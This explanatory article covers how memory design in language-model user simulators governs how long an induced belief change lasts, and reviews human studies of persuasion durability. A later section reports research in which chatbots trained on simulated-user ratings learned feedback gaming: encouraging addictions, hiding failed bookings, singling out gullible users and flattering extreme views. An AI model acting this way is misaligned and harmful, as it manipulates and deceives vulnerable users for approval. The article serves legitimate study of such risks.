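# Memory and persistence in language-model user simulators: how design decides how long an induced belief change lasts

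## Simulated users and what it means for a belief change to last

A user simulator is a computer program that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Most now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers use simulators to train chatbots, generate practice data and test systems before people use them. Some of these tests check whether a system learns to manipulate its users, so the simulated user's beliefs must be able to change. A person persuaded by a chatbot may still hold the new belief a month later, or may have drifted back to her old view. What a simulated user believes after a month depends on what the designer made the program keep.

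### How a user simulator works

User simulators are older than language models. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on simulating Chinese-speaking users, names the Agenda-Based User Simulator of 2007 as the most prominent of the early rule-based simulators. It kept the user's goals in a stack and chose each move by handwritten rules. These rules gave designers good control, but they took a lot of work to write and were hard to extend to new subjects. Today, designers usually prompt a ready-made language model to speak as a particular person.

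Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, give the general form. The simulator draws the user's next utterance, u_t, from the probability distribution

P(u_t | C_{t−1}, Ψ)

where C_{t−1} is the conversation so far and Ψ is the persona, the description of the person. The persona can be empty, in which case the model plays an average user. It can list attributes such as age and interests, or hold someone's whole history of chats and documents. The formula has no term for the date. It has no term for what the user believes either, unless the belief stands somewhere in the persona or the model can infer it from the conversation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, call language models "inherently stateless": the model keeps nothing of its own from one call to the next, and the surrounding program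 has to supply everything again.

A working user simulator can be as simple as a single prompt. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommender systems, includes one like this. The prompt contains a task description, an optional persona, what the user is looking for and the conversation so far, and the model returns the user's next message. A second version first asks the model separately whether the user would continue the conversation.

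In a more elaborate set-up, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. One language model wrote the users, giving each one in the therapy setting a name, an age, an occupation, a problem such as gambling or smoking, a short history, some habits of thought and an opening message. Another model rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, and the researchers computed the training reward from these ratings. Some of the chatbots learned to encourage the gambling and the smoking. The same experiment with real users would have exposed people with addictions to that encouragement.

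Most reasons for using simulators are more ordinary. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), in which simulated users answer a coding assistant's questions about what software they want, cites the ability to run large, reproducible experiments with much less time and effort than human participants would require. Huang and colleagues also cite privacy, because the developer needs less data from real users. Simulators save even more time in research on lasting belief change. A simulator can run through a month of sessions in an afternoon, while a one-month follow-up with people takes the full month and loses some participants.

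The drawback is that simulated users don't behave quite like real people. Models trained to be helpful assistants tend to keep acting like assistants when they play the user, and *MUSE* describes the results as too polite, too wordy and too well formed. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) lists other faults, including sycophancy (a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking) and persona drift, in which the simulated person gradually stops matching her description. A sycophantic user is persuaded too easily, and a drifting one can change her opinion when nobody has tried to persuade her. Some researchers therefore run simulated users alongside the people they stand for. *PRISM-X* (2026) built each persona from a real participant's demographics and self-description, and had the simulated twin rank the same four chatbots that the participant ranked.

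### Measuring an induced belief shift

Suppose a user rates a policy at 40 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). She then talks to a chatbot that argues for the policy, and afterwards rates it at 52. A month later the experimenter asks her to rate it again. The persuader here is a chatbot, but in other studies it is a person.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a scale of this kind with both people and simulated users in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They asked for a rating before the conversation, after each of the persuader's messages and at the end. Their score is the final rating minus the first, with the sign reversed if the persuader argued against the proposition, so a positive score always means the rating moved in the persuader's direction. The user in the example scores 12.

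Those 12 points may not all come from the persuasion. People give slightly different ratings when someone asks them twice, and conversation of any sort may move them a little. Moore and colleagues dealt with this through control conversations on an unrelated subject: a participant might rate the claim that social media are making people stupid, but spend the conversation on whether dogs are better than cats. The induced belief shift is the change among persuaded users minus the change among control users:

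D(t) = [P(t) − P(before)] − [K(t) − K(before)]

P is the average rating in the persuaded group, K the average in the control group, and t the time since the conversation ended. If the control users stay at 40, the induced shift in the example is D(0) = 12. Retention is the share of that first shift which is still there later:

R(t) = D(t) / D(0)

If the user answers 46 after a month and the control users are still at 40, R is 6/12, or 0.5. If favourable news has meanwhile raised the control users to 43, only 3 of her 6 points count as induced and R falls to 0.25, even though her answer is still 46. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an AI effect of 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation and 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the participants again, so about one seventh of the effect remained.

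Retention is a ratio of group averages, and the user in the example represents the average of many users. For a single person, the noise in three ratings can easily be larger than the shift. Even for a group, the ratio is unreliable when the first shift is small, because an error of one point in D(0) changes R only slightly if the shift is 12 but greatly if it is 2. R can also exceed 1, if the effect grows after the conversation, or be negative, if users end up further from the persuader's position than the control group.

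A simulator makes the control easier in one respect. The experimenter can start the same user twice from an identical description, once with the persuasive conversation and once without, which is impossible with a person. But even with identical descriptions, the two runs may differ in more than the persuasion. The model constructs the user from all the text in its context, including the persuasive messages, so those messages may also change what sort of person it simulates. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) develops a formal account of this kind of confounding in simulated experiments.

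### Turns, sessions and calendar time

The t in R(t) needs a unit. For a simulated user, it can be turns, tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), sessions (continuous conversations) or days. In ordinary life these roughly increase together, since a person who has had thirty sessions with a chatbot has usually lived through some weeks as well. But in a simulation, thirty sessions can take ten minutes, and a month of silence adds no text.

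People forget as time passes, whether or not they talk to anyone in the meantime. A language model has no information about how much time has passed between messages unless someone includes it in the input. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model in conversation as alternating between generating text and standing by. The model could in principle estimate elapsed time while generating, from the number of tokens it has produced, but it registers nothing while standing by. A one-second gap and a one-year gap therefore look the same when the next message arrives.

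Designers can supply the missing date. In *AMemGym* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember things over long periods, the simulator's prompt gives the date of the user's original profile and the current date. The model may still not behave as though the time between them had passed, and evidence from a related task is discouraging. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,864 conversations ending with a question that an assistant could either answer from earlier information or look up again. They varied the gap before that question between short, medium and long, and asked people which response was right. Without timestamps, the models agreed with the human choices about as often as chance, and with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a measure where chance is 50%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little,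 while further training helped more.

The study tested whether 2025 models would decide to look something up, and it did not measure beliefs. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a line reading "one month later" will, by itself, make a simulated user forget as much as a person forgets in a month. *ChronoState* (2026) instead gives the model the elapsed time as a separate number, outside the visible text.

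### The argument, the belief and the answer

When a simulated user "remembers" being persuaded by a chatbot, the simulation may preserve the text of the argument, the belief it produced, or the answer the user gives when asked.

People's memory of an argument, their beliefs and the answers they give often change independently. The user in the example might forget every reason the chatbot gave and still favour the policy, or she might be able to repeat the argument a month later but no longer accept it. Her answer can also depend on the wording of the question, what she thinks the questioner would like to hear, or her memory of saying 52 last time.

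A simulator that consists of one prompt stores only text, with no separate record of the belief. The model reads the text and produces an answer, which the experimenter treats as the belief. Since models usually choose their words with some randomness, the same text might yield 52 on one run and 47 on the next. A simulator can instead store the number 52 and discard the conversation, or keep an impression of the conversation without its content. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests whether assistants remember how users like to be treated, gives its simulator a memory whose entries leave out the subject matter and the exact numbers and dates. This memory records how the assistant treated the simulated user, but it would retain none of the reasons in a persuasive argument.

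Asking for a rating can also affect later ratings. A person who has said 52 aloud may repeat it to stay consistent, and in a simulator the question and reply may be added to the transcript that the model reads next time. *Why Bother Me Again?* avoids this by asking its test questions from a saved checkpoint and writing nothing back to the simulator's memory. An experimenter could use the same method to ask about a belief after a day, a week and a month without one measurement affecting the next, which is not possible with people.

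### Four designs

With an **episode reset**, the simulated user returns to her starting description when the episode ends. An episode is the stretch of training or testing over which the developer adds up the AI system's reward, and it may contain one or several sessions. Williams and colleagues used this design, with conversations of one or two exchanges that each began from a stored profile. They called the behaviour they found "feedback gaming" rather than the established term "feedback tampering", which they thought fit settings where the manipulation of users is deeper and lasts longer.

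With **carried history**, the text of earlier conversations stays in the simulator's input, either in full, cut to the most recent part, or summarized. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) gives its simulated user a summary of the facts established in earlier sessions of the same project. Only text carries over, so the model has to work out from it each time what the user now thinks.

A **memory store** is a database outside the model's input where the program records past events. Before the simulated user speaks, the program retrieves a few entries, typically those closest in meaning to the current topic and sometimes the more recent ones, and adds them to the prompt. The simulated user in *Momento* (2026) draws on earlier dialogue in this way, and each of its replies goes back into the store. An event can therefore stay in the database permanently without influencing a particular answer.

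A simulator with a **belief state** keeps an explicit record of what the user believes, as numbers or statements, and changes it by an update rule. Moore and colleagues' simulator uses a network of linked probabilities, and each argument in the persuader's message raises or lowers some of them. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) keeps a written report across sessions and instructs the model to change beliefs and values slowly and only for good reason, though emotions may respond to the current turn. The size of a change is calculated in the first simulator but depends on how the model interprets the instruction in the second.

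A simulated user can have a persistent record and still not be persuadable. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) also updates a stored state after every session, but the simulation determines when a preference changes, for instance when a user gradually loses interest in a favourite film director. The AI system under test can neither cause nor prevent these scripted changes, so the record contains no induced change whose retention could be measured.

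Real systems mix the designs. Moore and colleagues' simulator generates replies from both the belief state and the conversation history, and *Why Bother Me Again?* combines a fixed profile, a script for each session and a memory. For the user who moved from 40 to 52, a mixed system might store 40 in her profile, 52 in an old transcript and a third number in her belief state, and the model would see all three. The four designs give different answers when used separately and the experimenter asks her again after a month. In a mixed system, the answer also depends on which stored value the model follows.

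## How long belief change lasts in people

Most persuasion experiments end minutes after the conversation, when participants rate the disputed claim a second time. When researchers have contacted the same people again days or months later, their results have ranged from no measurable loss after two weeks to the loss of about six-sevenths of the effect by the tenth month. The length of the delay explains some of that range, but results also differ between studies with equally long delays, so the topic and the method of persuasion probably matter too.

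### Political opinions after one month and after ten

The largest follow-ups concern British policy questions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had UK adults talk for about nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them of a political position. In one of three experiments, they asked for people's opinions again a month later. By then, 36% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained in a set of conversations on ten issues, and 42% in a set on a wider range of issues. Talking to GPT-4o had moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, further than reading a 200-word message by the same model. These figures imply an immediate shift of roughly ten points, of which about four remained after a month.

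*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by some of the same researchers, reports a much longer follow-up. AI systems and several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argued with participants about ten UK policies. Participants rated each policy on three 0–100 scales, which the researchers averaged. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10). Of the 4,055 people in the experiments on attitudes, 2,782 (69%) responded.

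In this follow-up, the AI effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) ran from 0.4 to 3.3, so a small effect probably remained. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9. Because that interval contains zero, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of talking to a human persuader.

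Months later, 14% of the AI's starting effect and 5% of the human persuaders' remained. These shares are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion fades more slowly. Dividing the ends of each interval by the starting effect gives a range of about 3% to 26% for the AI and −15% to 26% for the human persuaders, and this still ignores the error in the starting effects. The follow-up does establish that people who had talked to an AI were still 1.5 points further in the persuader's direction than people who had talked to a human.

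The AI effect showed no sign of fading faster than the human one, though there was reason to expect it would. The AI systems sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people little time to examine the claims or think of objections, and earlier research suggests that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last.

The effect on behaviour was harder to detect later. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants the same choice with a new bonus and could detect neither effect. A single small donation is a noisy measure, but someone testing a simulated user shouldn't assume that changes in what the user says and does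 fade at the same rate.

Other political work is broadly consistent with partial decay. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments by Lin and colleagues in which short AI dialogues shifted voters' preferences in three countries, with part of the effect lasting more than a month.

### Studies that found little or no decay

The best-known claim that belief change lasts concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, using evidence chosen for those reasons, while control participants discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20%. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten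 days and after two months. The published article, as quoted by Nieman Lab, claimed that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

The exact figures behind that claim need some care because *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the article described them, and a programming error had put extraneous rows into the public dataset. Costello and his co-authors reported that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, significance and substantive size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not an author, as saying that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.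 Those experiments are good evidence that the dialogues work, but they support the claim of durability only if they included a follow-up.

At the end of September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment after screening. According to the accompanying abstract, the effect "remained 2 months later", which could mean that it didn't decay or that it decayed only partly. If most of the shift was still there at two months, this result is far from the political ones, since the GPT-4o conversations had lost more than half of their effect after one month.

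Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim from a much smaller study in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They had 53 people in Hong Kong read scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rate the immorality of each act from 1 to 9. Participants discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of them rated the scenarios again, and Teng and colleagues concluded that the effect had persisted and strengthened.

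The average ratings suggest that the induced shift held steady. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating dropped by 0.50 points immediately and by 0.67 points at the follow-up two weeks later. Ratings of the control scenarios, which nobody had argued about, also fell, by 0.03 and then by 0.20. Subtracting the control drop from the chatbot drop, as in the formula for D(t), gives an induced shift of 0.47 points on both occasions, so R is almost exactly 1.

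The design also makes persuasion hard to separate from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high ratings to fall and unusually low ones to rise when people rate the same thing again. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so it pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move without persuasion. The control scenarios started near the middle on average, so they would not show the same movement. Because regression to the mean doesn't wear off, an experimenter could easily mistake it for a permanent change of belief. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule it out, but a result from 47 people with this design needs repeating. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small to begin with and no longer detectable after two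 weeks.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) has a larger sample. Its 400 participants rated their own intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to admit that they might be wrong, before a dialogue with an AI, after it and 14 days later. The advantage over the control group was 0.187 points at both later measurements, and the paper reports a retention of 1.02. But the confidence interval for the difference between those two measurements runs from −0.092 to 0.091, about half of the effect in either direction, so "no detectable decay" here means that the true retention could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5.

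Some induced shifts fade within a week. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 American Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot that either explained how Republicans think about environmental policy or discussed cats and dogs. The conversations about policy made participants feel warmer towards Republicans. When 924 of the 1,104 returned a week later, only a faint trace of the effect remained.

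*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared a personalized AI dialogue with a textbook passage as ways of correcting popular myths. The AI worked better at first but lost more of its effect over two months, and the two methods ended up close together, both still ahead of a neutral control. The paper suggests that the AI's explanations may have been convincing in the short run merely because they were easier to read. It also gives a simpler explanation, that any correction people see only once will fade. Even if both effects fade at the same rate, the gap between them narrows. If shifts of 12 and 6 points both lose half their size, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 3 without either shift having been more superficial.

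### Advertising and canvassing

Studies of persuasion without AI also vary in how long the effects last. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment conducted with the Texas governor's 2006 re-election campaign. The campaign let the researchers randomize when and where it aired about two million dollars' worth of ads, and they polled voters throughout. The ads raised support for the governor considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

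Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, found an effect that lasted much longer. Canvassers in Miami talked with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. A control group talked about recycling instead. Voters who had talked about prejudice became more accepting of transgender people than the control group, and the difference remained three months later.

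Doorstep conversations do not always have lasting effects, though. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and found that contact early in a campaign could change voters' preferences, but that the change usually disappeared before election day. One difference is that voters keep hearing arguments from the other side during an election campaign, whereas few people hear a rebuttal of a conversation about transgender neighbours. The effects of ordinary conversations between supporters of different parties can also fade. The paper on synthetic contact cites an experiment in which they had disappeared by a three-month follow-up.

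The table orders the results by time since the conversation or message. The last column gives retention, R(t), as a number where the source supports one and as a description otherwise.

| Time since persuasion | Source | Outcome | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth towards Republicans | Small remainder |
| 1–2 weeks | Gerber and colleagues | Support for a candidate after advertising | Largely gone |
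| 10 days | Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | No decline, according to the 2024 article |
| 2 weeks | *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Self-rated intellectual humility | 1.02 |
| 2 weeks | Teng and colleagues | More lenient moral judgements | About 1.0, calculated from average ratings |
| 1 month | Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | 0.36–0.42 |
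| Over 1 month | Lin and colleagues, reviewed by Noels and colleagues | Voters' preferences | Partial |
| 2 months | Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Effect still present |
| 2 months | *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* | Belief in popular myths | Partial |
| 3 months | Broockman and Kalla | Acceptance of transgender people | Effect still present |
| 4.5 months | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Donations | Not detectable |
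| 5–10 months | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Political opinions, AI persuader | 0.14 |
| 5–10 months | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Political opinions, human persuader | 0.05, not distinguishable from zero |

The rows measure different things, so they do not form one decay curve. If they were combined, belief change would seem weaker after a week than after three months, because the one-week rows concern feelings about the other party and votes in a contested election. A designer who wants a simulated user to forget at a human rate therefore has to decide what kind of belief the user should hold. Even for political opinions after AI conversations, there are only a few measured points to fit a curve to.

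### Persistence from message to message

Simulated users often exist for only one long conversation, with no calendar time passing, so it would help to know how influence fades from one message to the next. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimated this from 390,447 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot had become sentient.

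In their statistical model, every chatbot message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that the person's next messages will endorse one too. The influence of that message then decays exponentially. After k further messages by the person, the share still left is

e^(−λk), with λ = 0.86

which corresponds to a half-life of 0.81 messages. About 42% of the influence is left after one message and about 8% after three, so a single remark by the chatbot soon stops mattering.

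The chatbot's influence nevertheless stays high for longer stretches, because the chatbot keeps adding to it. Mehta and colleagues compared the accumulated influence at one point in a conversation with its value some messages later, and still found a relationship after nine messages by the person. People's own messages also influence them. When a person endorses a delusion in writing, the effect on her later messages has a half-life of 2.40 messages, about three times that of a chatbot's remark. A chatbot's claim can therefore influence a person for longer if she repeats it.

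These numbers support only narrow conclusions because the participants had been through severe episodes and donated their logs to a study of harm, and there was no control group. The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. A half-life of less than one message is not evidence about the following week. Experiments that collect a rating after every message, as Moore and colleagues did with their belief traces, come closer to measuring the belief itself.

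### Keeping the belief without the argument

Several classic experiments show that a changed opinion can last after people forget the arguments for it.

In Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones while the experimenter gave them scores fixed in advance. Even after learning that the scores were fixed, participants given high scores still rated their own ability higher than participants given low scores did. A longer debriefing, which also explained that people tend to keep beliefs after the evidence for them is discredited, reduced this difference much more.

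Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, showed the same for a belief about other people. Participants read case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and then learned that the cases were fictitious. Most still believed in the connection, and those who had written down an explanation for it believed in it more firmly. The debriefing had not addressed these explanations, which participants had come up with themselves. This may be relevant to chatbots that ask users to reason aloud, since those users also produce their own arguments, which a later correction might not address.

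Both experiments took place within a single session, and the participants still remembered what they had read and knew that it was false. The experiments therefore show that a belief can persist after people learn that the evidence for it is false, but they cannot show how long it persists.

According to the theory of "online" processing in voter research, people adjust an overall impression as each piece of information arrives and then forget the details. Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau tested this in *The Responsive Voter* (1995). They gave people campaign material about two fictional candidates and questioned them again after delays of up to a month. Participants soon forgot most of the material, but their preference between the candidates still reflected how much they had liked the material when they read it.

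In *Remembering and Voting* (2012), Coronel and colleagues showed patients with severe amnesia the positions of fictional candidates. The patients could not recall the positions later, but they consistently voted for the candidate who agreed with them. Although few patients took part, the results show that a candidate's positions can influence a vote without normal memory of them.

If voters always kept a running impression of this kind, the Texan advertisements should have had a lasting effect. Gerber and colleagues noticed this conflict and thought their result fitted priming better, meaning that an advertisement briefly makes certain considerations come to mind more easily. The fictional candidates also had no opponents outside the laboratory, while Texan voters kept hearing about the governor from other people. Impressions may well last when undisturbed but usually be disturbed during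 an election.

### Losing the belief with the correction

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a long line of research on the continued influence effect, in which false claims keep shaping people's reasoning after an explicit retraction. Corrections often work at first, but then the old belief returns.

In *Memory Failure Predicts Belief Regression after the Correction of Misinformation* (2023), Swire-Thompson and colleagues had 612 people rate how much they believed 16 false and 16 true statements. Some participants then learned which statements were false, rated them all again, and said whether they remembered what they had been told about each. A month later they answered the same questions. Many had gone back to believing the false statements, and memory for the correction accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in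 how far belief had returned. Cases in which people remembered the correction but rejected it remained about as common as before, while cases in which they had forgotten it roughly quadrupled.

This is strong evidence that forgetting and the return of the belief occur together, but it doesn't show which causes the other. A participant who believes a statement again may conclude that the researchers told her it was true, in which case her belief has changed her memory. Ruling this out requires an experiment that improves people's memory directly.

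*Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance against Misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants in total. The experiments used short texts, videos and a game that warn people about misleading arguments before they encounter them. Protection from the texts and videos could last a month, while protection from the game seemed to wear off sooner. Reminders designed to strengthen people's memory of the lesson slowed the decay. Because the researchers assigned the reminders, the order of cause and effect is clearer. But a reminder also repeats part of the original message, so it may persuade people again as well as help them remember. The experiments also measured resistance to misleading material rather than belief in a particular claim.

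The two bodies of evidence may be less contradictory than they look, because the same month of forgetting may leave a new opinion in place but bring an old one back. A voter who reads about an unknown candidate has no earlier opinion to return to, so the impression can remain after the details are forgotten. A person who learns that a familiar claim is false still remembers the claim, and it may continue to sound true, especially since repetition makes statements more believable. She has to remember the correction to reject it. None of the experiments above compared the two situations directly, so this remains a hypothesis, but it suggests that designers should not set a single forgetting rate for every belief a simulated user holds.

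Losing a belief also differs from losing a skill. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge over four weeks whether news items were real, sometimes with an AI to discuss them with. Accuracy was 21% higher with the AI. On new items without it, participants did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, the benefit of a chatbot's help in telling true claims from false ones also tended to fade within a week (p = 0.09, not statistically significant by the usual standard). The benefit of static text or links showed no such decline. These results are weak evidence of how long a particular belief lasts, since a person can stay convinced that one story is false without getting any better at judging the next.

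### What a follow-up average leaves out

Follow-up studies lose participants. Teng and colleagues retained 89% of theirs over two weeks, the study of partisan warmth retained 84% over one week, and the ten-month political follow-up retained 69%. The people who return may be more cooperative or more interested in the subject than those who don't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* partly addressed this by recalculating the immediate effect for only the conversations it followed up. It also found that people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human returned at the same rate, and that the AI's lead remained after corrections for drop-out. These two findings support the comparison between AI and human persuaders, but they don't show that the people who dropped out would also have kept 14% of the shift. The follow-up was also not preregistered, unlike the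 original experiments.

Nearly all of the chatbot studies took only one follow-up measurement, which is a more serious obstacle to estimating a decay curve. The AI effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up, but it could have dropped to 2 within six weeks and stayed there, or declined a little every month. The delay before that follow-up also ranged from 5 to 10 months across participants, and the published figure averages over all of them. The conspiracy study is the exception, with measurements after ten days and after two months.

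Beliefs in control groups can change too, as they did in the moral scenarios, and over ten months they may change a lot. Subtracting that change doesn't remove the effects of events that influence the treatment and control groups differently. For example, someone persuaded by a chatbot about a policy may then read about it or argue with a friend, and become more or less convinced. The later measurement includes these effects, and in one sense it should, because the conversation led to them. A simulated user has no such experiences if nothing is simulated between the conversation and the later measurement, so the designer has to decide whether the decay rate should account for them.

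An average retention of 14% could mean that every participant kept a seventh of their shift, or that one in seven kept all of it while the others returned to where they began. The difference matters most for people who changed sides. Immediately after talking to an AI, 48% of the participants who had opposed a policy supported it, but we can't tell from the average ten months later how many still did. In the study of Democrats, the small amount of warmth that remained after a week was strongest among the most extreme partisans, which suggests that people differ in how much they retain. A simulator in which every user keeps exactly a seventh of every shift would match the published average, but it might not reproduce any users who stay persuaded.

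## Simulators that reset at every episode

At each reset, the program discards the conversation and reloads the user's original description, so nothing the persuader said carries over to the next episode.

After a reset, the persuaded group's average rating in the formula for D(t) returns to P(before) and the control group's returns to K(before). Apart from random variation in the model's answers, both changes are then zero, so retention past the episode boundary is zero, however large the first shift was. A simulated user who moved from 40 to 52 answers 40 in the next episode, whether it is set an hour or a year later.

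Within an episode, the belief change can last, but only through the text the simulator receives. In *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulators on human conversations, the next user utterance depends only on the task context and the conversation so far. If the program cut the persuasive messages from that input, the change could disappear mid-conversation.

A simulated user's starting description can include past events. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical triage chatbots, divides the description into a persona with lasting traits and a scenario for the episode. The persona might be a parent in South Africa with little time, and the scenario might be that their child was diagnosed with an ear infection and now has a stiff neck and fever. The ear infection is part of the user's history, but it is written into the scenario rather than carried over from an earlier episode.

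### What chatbots learned from users who start afresh

The 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues shows how much an AI system can learn from simulated users like these. Most of the training used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the largest model in a follow-up check had 27 billion parameters. Because the experiment is early and its models were small, it is better evidence of what this kind of training can produce than of how current systems behave.

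The researchers built four settings and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 128,000 starting states for them in advance. GPT-4o-mini supplied the users' ratings in the action-advice setting, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied them in the other three.

| Setting | Exchanges | Starting states | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | 76,800 | To encourage harmful habits |
| Booking assistance | 2 | 12,800 | To hide failed bookings or steer users away from booking |
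| Action advice | 2 | 25,600 | To nudge undecided users towards a risky action |
| Political questions | 1 | 12,800 | To agree with the user, however extreme the view |

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a model on individual replies labelled good or bad, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Williams and colleagues applied it in rounds. In each round, they had the newest chatbot talk to users, then used the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

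The original model had been through safety training and behaved well except in some of the action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

In these first runs, every user rewarded the harmful replies, which is implausible for therapy because many people would rather be told to stop gambling. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users rated the chatbot highly when it approved of their habit, and the others did so when it advised against it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their habit, while it treated nearly everyone else properly.

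In that experiment, the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot could distinguish them with much less information. In a variant where half the users were gameable, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another variant, the starting descriptions were identical, so the chatbot could identify a user's type only by talking to her. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

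### Rewards that arrive within the conversation

None of this required a lasting change in the user's beliefs. In the therapy and political settings, she already wanted approval when she wrote her first message. The chatbot gave it, and the rating followed immediately.

The booking chatbot left some users falsely believing they had a ticket, because they could not see the error message. That belief only had to last until they gave their rating. Williams and colleagues remark that real users would probably discover such a lie eventually, but the simulated episode ended before that could happen.

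Action advice comes closest to persuasion. A user might ask whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot's reply, another model estimated how likely she was to try it, and the program randomly determined whether she did. If she took the risky action, the program gave her a good experience, which could raise her later ratings. The researchers call this unrealistic. The chatbot gained by changing the user's mind, but the change had to last only one more exchange.

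The experiment can't show whether a chatbot would learn to change users' values to get better ratings from them later, because a user with altered values disappears at the end of the episode, before she can rate another conversation.

The chatbots sometimes wrote as though they expected the user to return. In one conversation, the researchers asked for private reasoning before the reply, and the chatbot wrote that it needed to validate a methamphetamine user's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. The model was not rewarded for return visits, so the idea may have come from its earlier training. The idea may also have had little effect on the reply, because the researchers repeatedly pressed the model for its deepest motives in their instructions, and Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what determines an answer.

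They also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour. Training was unstable at that length, which they attributed to their training method. The result is weak evidence on whether longer contact is safer, and even a ten-step conversation is a single episode.

### Training environments in 2025 and 2026

Later training environments have often kept the same structure. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight environments, each of which begins with a reset function. One, PersuadeGym, trains a system to change people's minds. The simulated user starts at "Strongly Agree" on a controversial claim, and the system has up to 20 steps to move the user down a seven-level scale to "Strongly Disagree". The reward is the number of levels moved divided by six, so moving the user from strong agreement to neutral gives 0.5.

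PersuadeGym therefore directly rewards changing the user's belief, but it counts only the change that appears during the conversation. An argument that the user would still accept a month later gets no more reward than one whose flaws she would notice that same evening.

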